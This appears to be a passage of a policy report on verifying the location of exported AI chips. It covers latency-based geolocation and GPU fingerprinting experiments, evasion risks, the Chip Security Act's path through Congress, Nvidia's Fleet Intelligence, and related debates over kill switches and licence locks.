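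They then reversed the direction and had measuring devices around the world contact a machine with an Nvidia B200, a newer AI chip. Of the 169 devices that got a response, one reported an impossibly short time, apparently because its registered position was wrong. Measurements from the other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all eleven false locations. The closest device received its answer in 0.79 milliseconds, so the machine could be at most 79 km from it. An older V100 chip had no device that close and could be placed only within 270 km.

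These results support the CAIS Action Fund's figure where landmarks are dense. But the timed replies came from the rented computer's network connection, not from a key inside the GPU, and nobody tried to cheat. Alpay and Alpay used a separate fingerprint of the GPU's internal timing to connect the location to a particular chip.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tested fingerprints more directly, as a substitute for secret keys. No two GPUs leave the factory exactly alike. The test program makes many parts of the chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs slightly from one GPU to the next. The inspector supplies a number, called a seed, that changes which parts are used and how long each waits, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. The seed serves the same purpose as the random challenge in attestation.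 The inspector would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before the chip is sold, and later ask for one of them without warning.

Tee and Happel rented 24 of Nvidia's H200 GPUs and ran the program on each one ten times per seed, using two seeds, for 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as the stored record and tried to match the other two to it. They identified the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time from a single run, and every time when they took the better match of two runs.

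That is impressive for chips of the same model, but the test covered only 24, and an export check would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands. Near matches become more likely as the register grows. The test also involved finding the closest match among the 24 recorded chips, whereas an inspector would have to decide whether to reject a chip that might not be on record. Tee and Happel say further work is needed to establish whether the fingerprints survive transport, power cycles and changes of temperature, and whether a cheat could simulate them.

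The fingerprint is also slow. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and a one per cent variation would be 29 milliseconds, more than the fibre delay between Singapore and Shenzhen. In its present form, the fingerprint might help show which chip replied, but the timing used to locate it would have to come from something much faster or much steadier.

### What could defeat the check

Tee and Happel proposed fingerprints because someone who holds a chip may be able to extract its key. They could then use a small computer in Singapore to sign challenges while the chip worked in Shenzhen, and the replies would arrive on time. Nvidia did not design its confidential computing to withstand advanced physical attacks. But extraction requires specialised laboratory equipment, and because each chip has its own key, a smuggler with ten thousand chips would have to extract ten thousand keys. Key extraction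 is a more plausible threat from a government than from an ordinary trafficker.

A much simpler way to evade the check is to keep the chip offline. Some data centres keep their machines off the internet for security, and chips in transit or in a warehouse cannot reply either. Avellar and Grunewald note that the check would miss any diversion during shipping. If somebody keeps a register of where buyers said their chips would be, a chip's failure to reply can prompt an investigation. But it does not show where the chip went, and legitimate offline data centres would need another kind of check, such as an inspection.

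Chips already sold are another difficulty, because their hardware may support attestation while their firmware lacks the location check. In December 2025 Nvidia said that its location software would come first to its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, and that it was still examining options for older chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). Owners could also undo an update by restoring old firmware. The H100 appears to have some protection against this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes it as probably not secure enough. If so, a reliable check might require new chips.

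## The dispute over location checks on exported AI chips

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the US Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with his company's chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion. Hardly anyone now denies the smuggling, so the dispute is mostly about how to stop it.

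*Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, describes a prosecution in which the defendants allegedly staged dummy servers at a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. An inspector who counted boxes and read labels might have found nothing wrong. Signed replies from the chips would have been much harder to fake, because a dummy server has no key to sign with.

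### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips sent abroad. The latest available draft, an amendment dated 28 June 2026 (House Rules Committee, 2026), gives the department a year after enactment to impose the requirement on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern, so showing that a chip is not in China could be enough.

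The mechanism need not be inside the chip, despite its name. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the definition that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, which covers physical measures as well as hardware, firmware and software. The definition offers about four methods, of which the Commerce Department could require just one.

One kind of location check is a periodic inspection or inventory at the buyer's data centre. Another is a company's written certification that it still has all its chips. An undated draft from the House Rules Committee allowed only companies with American headquarters, and their subsidiaries, to certify, and only if the Commerce Department found that they kept continuous and secure control of the chips. A company like Microsoft, which runs its own data centres abroad, could qualify, but a Malaysian cloud company could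 not. The draft also allowed "ping-based location verification", in which a server at a known location times the chip's replies.

Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections. An owner who knows the date can move equipment before the inspector arrives. The dummy server case suggests she is right to worry.

The original bill of May 2025 was stricter about the method. It required location verification for every covered chip within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The text published by the House Select Committee on China covered chips under export classifications 3A090 and 3A001.z, which mainly capture data-centre chips above a set level of performance, as well as computers that contain those chips.

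That first version required companies with export licences to tell Commerce if a chip had been diverted, tampered with or found somewhere other than the location on its licence. It also let Commerce keep a record of each chip's current location and user, as PolicyRisk notes. The March 2026 version extends to companies that do not need a licence. Anyone involved in producing, selling or transferring AI chips would have to give Commerce information on request, according to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). Commerce would report to Congress on how well the mechanisms worked.

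CBO expects the work to require ten more government employees and cost the government $12 million up to 2031. It found that supplying the required information would cost companies less than $214 million a year, the threshold at which the law treats a mandate as expensive. That estimate excludes the cost of the security mechanisms themselves, because conditions on an export licence are not legally mandates.

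### From introduction to the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the bill in the Senate and House in May 2025. It made little visible progress until 26 March 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reported a vote of 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. The Bloomberg article also said the bill had become more urgent because a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro had been indicted a week earlier for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

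In July the bill's supporters moved to add it and two other chip export bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach the three bills when Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last important approval on 3 December, the day of Huang's testimony. One of the other two bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, and the third would restrict exports of chipmaking machines.

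The Chip Security Act is therefore likely to become law, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. But as of 4 December, the final text had not yet appeared and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress can also drop a measure late, as in 2025, when Nvidia successfully lobbied to remove a different chip-export measure from that year's defence bill. Faisal describes the Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the negotiators kept the choice of methods.

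### Whether the industry can do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in an interview published on 12 November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

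Foster's account is second-hand, and he admits that Nvidia put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's later conduct supports him. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their GPUs across data centres, and in May 2026 it made the service generally available for free, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). The service shows customers a map of their GPUs, monitors their health and checks their integrity cryptographically. It also checks whether chips are at authorised locations, using server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

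On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia described the software as a secure way to verify the location and identity of its products, and said it would also keep checking customers' sites in person. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

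The software monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, which shows that large numbers of chips can be tracked when their owners cooperate. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took far more chips than that to China in 2024 and 2025. Smugglers will not willingly run the software, so a check that works against a hostile owner needs signed, timed replies and someone to follow up when a chip stops responding.

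The industry's objection therefore has some force against the 2025 bill, which required location verification for every chip. It is much weaker against the March 2026 version, because that text requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect, and companies have counted their stock for centuries.

### What the check would be worth

The most thorough recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. The paper, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares methods by whether an outsider can verify the result, how accurate and secure the method is, and how easily an inspector can repeat it. The researchers preferred timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious cases. They rated timed replies as more robust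 than inventory software, video inspections or asking owners to mail chips to an inspector. Timed replies would also be cheaper than physical inspections and scale better as the number of chips grows.

CSET judged the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It thought that location checks would help mainly by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive, but that their serious shortcomings had received too little attention. Some supporters suggest a larger benefit. Senator Elizabeth Warren, for example, wants every exported chip tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to". Voltgrid News reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which is too coarse to distinguish Singapore from Johor.

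A location check also cannot show who is using a chip. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott telling the hearing that Chinese developers were reportedly remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips would pass every location check. Commerce issued separate rules on remote access in November.

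CSET also recommended making one body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after the chip changes hands, and for reporting any that are elsewhere. That body could be the Commerce Department's export bureau, the chip designers or a trusted third party. But CSET wanted a third party certified by the bureau to run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

Nvidia currently has this conflict, because it sells the chips and also runs the software that might expose its customers. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a new compliance chief will answer to both Huang and the board. That falls well short of outside control. CSET suggested that the law let companies choose their own methods at first and require particular ones only after a period of testing.

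### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker AI chip that Nvidia had designed for China to stay below American performance limits. The US government had blocked its sale in April and had agreed to allow it again only two weeks before the summons. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It told Nvidia to explain itself and supply documents, but published no evidence that the H20 contained either function.

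Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer answer titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He addressed Washington as much as Beijing, arguing that a built-in shutdown function would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. He accepted features like those that find or wipe a lost phone, because they are optional software that the user controls. Fleet Intelligence fitted that description at launch, but fits it less well now that some customers have to run it.

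Despite the denial, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 during August, and Nvidia reportedly told suppliers to stop work on the chip.

Critics of location checks can fairly point out that the proposal alone gave Beijing a reason to distrust American chips, months before any committee voted on it. The bill might not have applied to the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall below the limits that define a covered chip. But it is hard to say how much the proposal contributed to the lost sales. China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and its officials reportedly resented a remark by the US commerce secretary that America was not selling China even its third-best technology.

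Nvidia also has fewer sales to lose in China now that it has stopped selling its licensed H200 chips there. Buyers elsewhere matter more, and some may welcome a check that makes chips easier to get. Commerce's November rules require a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with a hub in Malaysia, complained to Martin that the rules burdened honest customers and risked "vilifying an entire region". But if promising to use Fleet Intelligence would help his customers get approval, he said, "we're going to do it".

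Rudometkin is only one seller, with few other sources of comparable chips, but his answer suggests that foreign buyers compare a location check with their alternative, which may be a long wait for a licence. An August draft from the House Rules Committee (2025) offered the same bargain, suggesting that better detection of smuggling could allow larger and faster shipments to more countries. Buyers may be less willing to accept this bargain once another country can offer chips nearly as good.

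### New security holes and the Clipper chip

A location check could also create security problems. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that American government agencies and companies buy the same chips as foreign customers. An attacker who found a flaw in the check might learn where the US military keeps its AI chips, or disable them.

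The risk of exposing chips' locations is real, especially if one organisation keeps a register of them all. But a timed reply adds little to what chips can already do. Recent Nvidia chips can sign challenges for cloud customers, and a chip can answer a landmark server without a shutdown function. An inspection adds no code to the chip. The warning about disabled chips applies mainly to another part of the 2025 Senate bill, under which Commerce and the Defense Department would have to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips.

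Writers on AI governance seldom mention the Pentium III. They usually compare location checks with the Clipper chip, as Reber did in his blog post. The Clinton administration announced this encryption chip in 1993, mainly for telephones. Each chip had a secret key, and two government agencies each held half of it. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to the calls. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could forge the data investigators needed to identify the right key, so that the calls stayed encrypted but the government couldn't listen. Few people bought phones with the chip, and the government gave up on it within a few years.

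Reber's comparison with Clipper is a good argument against a remote shutdown function, because whoever controlled or stole the means of using it would have power over every customer's machines. It is a weaker argument against a location check. The government held Clipper's keys so that it could decrypt private conversations, whereas a chip's reply to a landmark server reveals only which chip replied and how quickly. The server verifies the chip's signature with a public key, so nobody needs to store the chips' secret keys. Clipper is a better guide to the commercial risk, since foreign buyers had an obvious reason to avoid a telephone that the American government could tap.

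### Chips that would need a licence to run

Foster plans to go further than the Chip Security Act. According to Newsroom America, he told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in the new year requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs. Under the bill, a system would verify the licence before a chip could connect.

One way to enforce such a rule is to make the chip require signed permits, each good for a certain period or amount of computation. When a permit ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until its owner obtained another. This would work even against smugglers who keep their chips offline, because their permits would eventually run out. But whoever issued the permits could also cut off a lawful customer, which is close to the power that China's regulator suspected Nvidia of having and that Nvidia denied.

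The basic technology exists, since Intel has sold server processors with functions that stay locked until the buyer pays for a licence. But that lock only has to deter companies from underpaying Intel, while an export lock would have to withstand smugglers, and perhaps a government, with physical access to the chip. No company has publicly shown an AI chip with a lock that can do this. Such a lock would probably require new hardware, and the millions of chips already in use would remain unlocked.

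Metering would record how much computation chips do, so that a regulator could tell whether someone had trained a very large AI model. Chips already count some of their operations to help programmers improve performance, but the owner's software reads the counts and could falsify them. A regulator would also have to work out which of thousands of chips were used to train the same model. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model in training, which inspectors could later compare with the developer's records. His scheme is still a research proposal, but Commerce could order inspections under the Chip Security Act as soon as its rules took effect.
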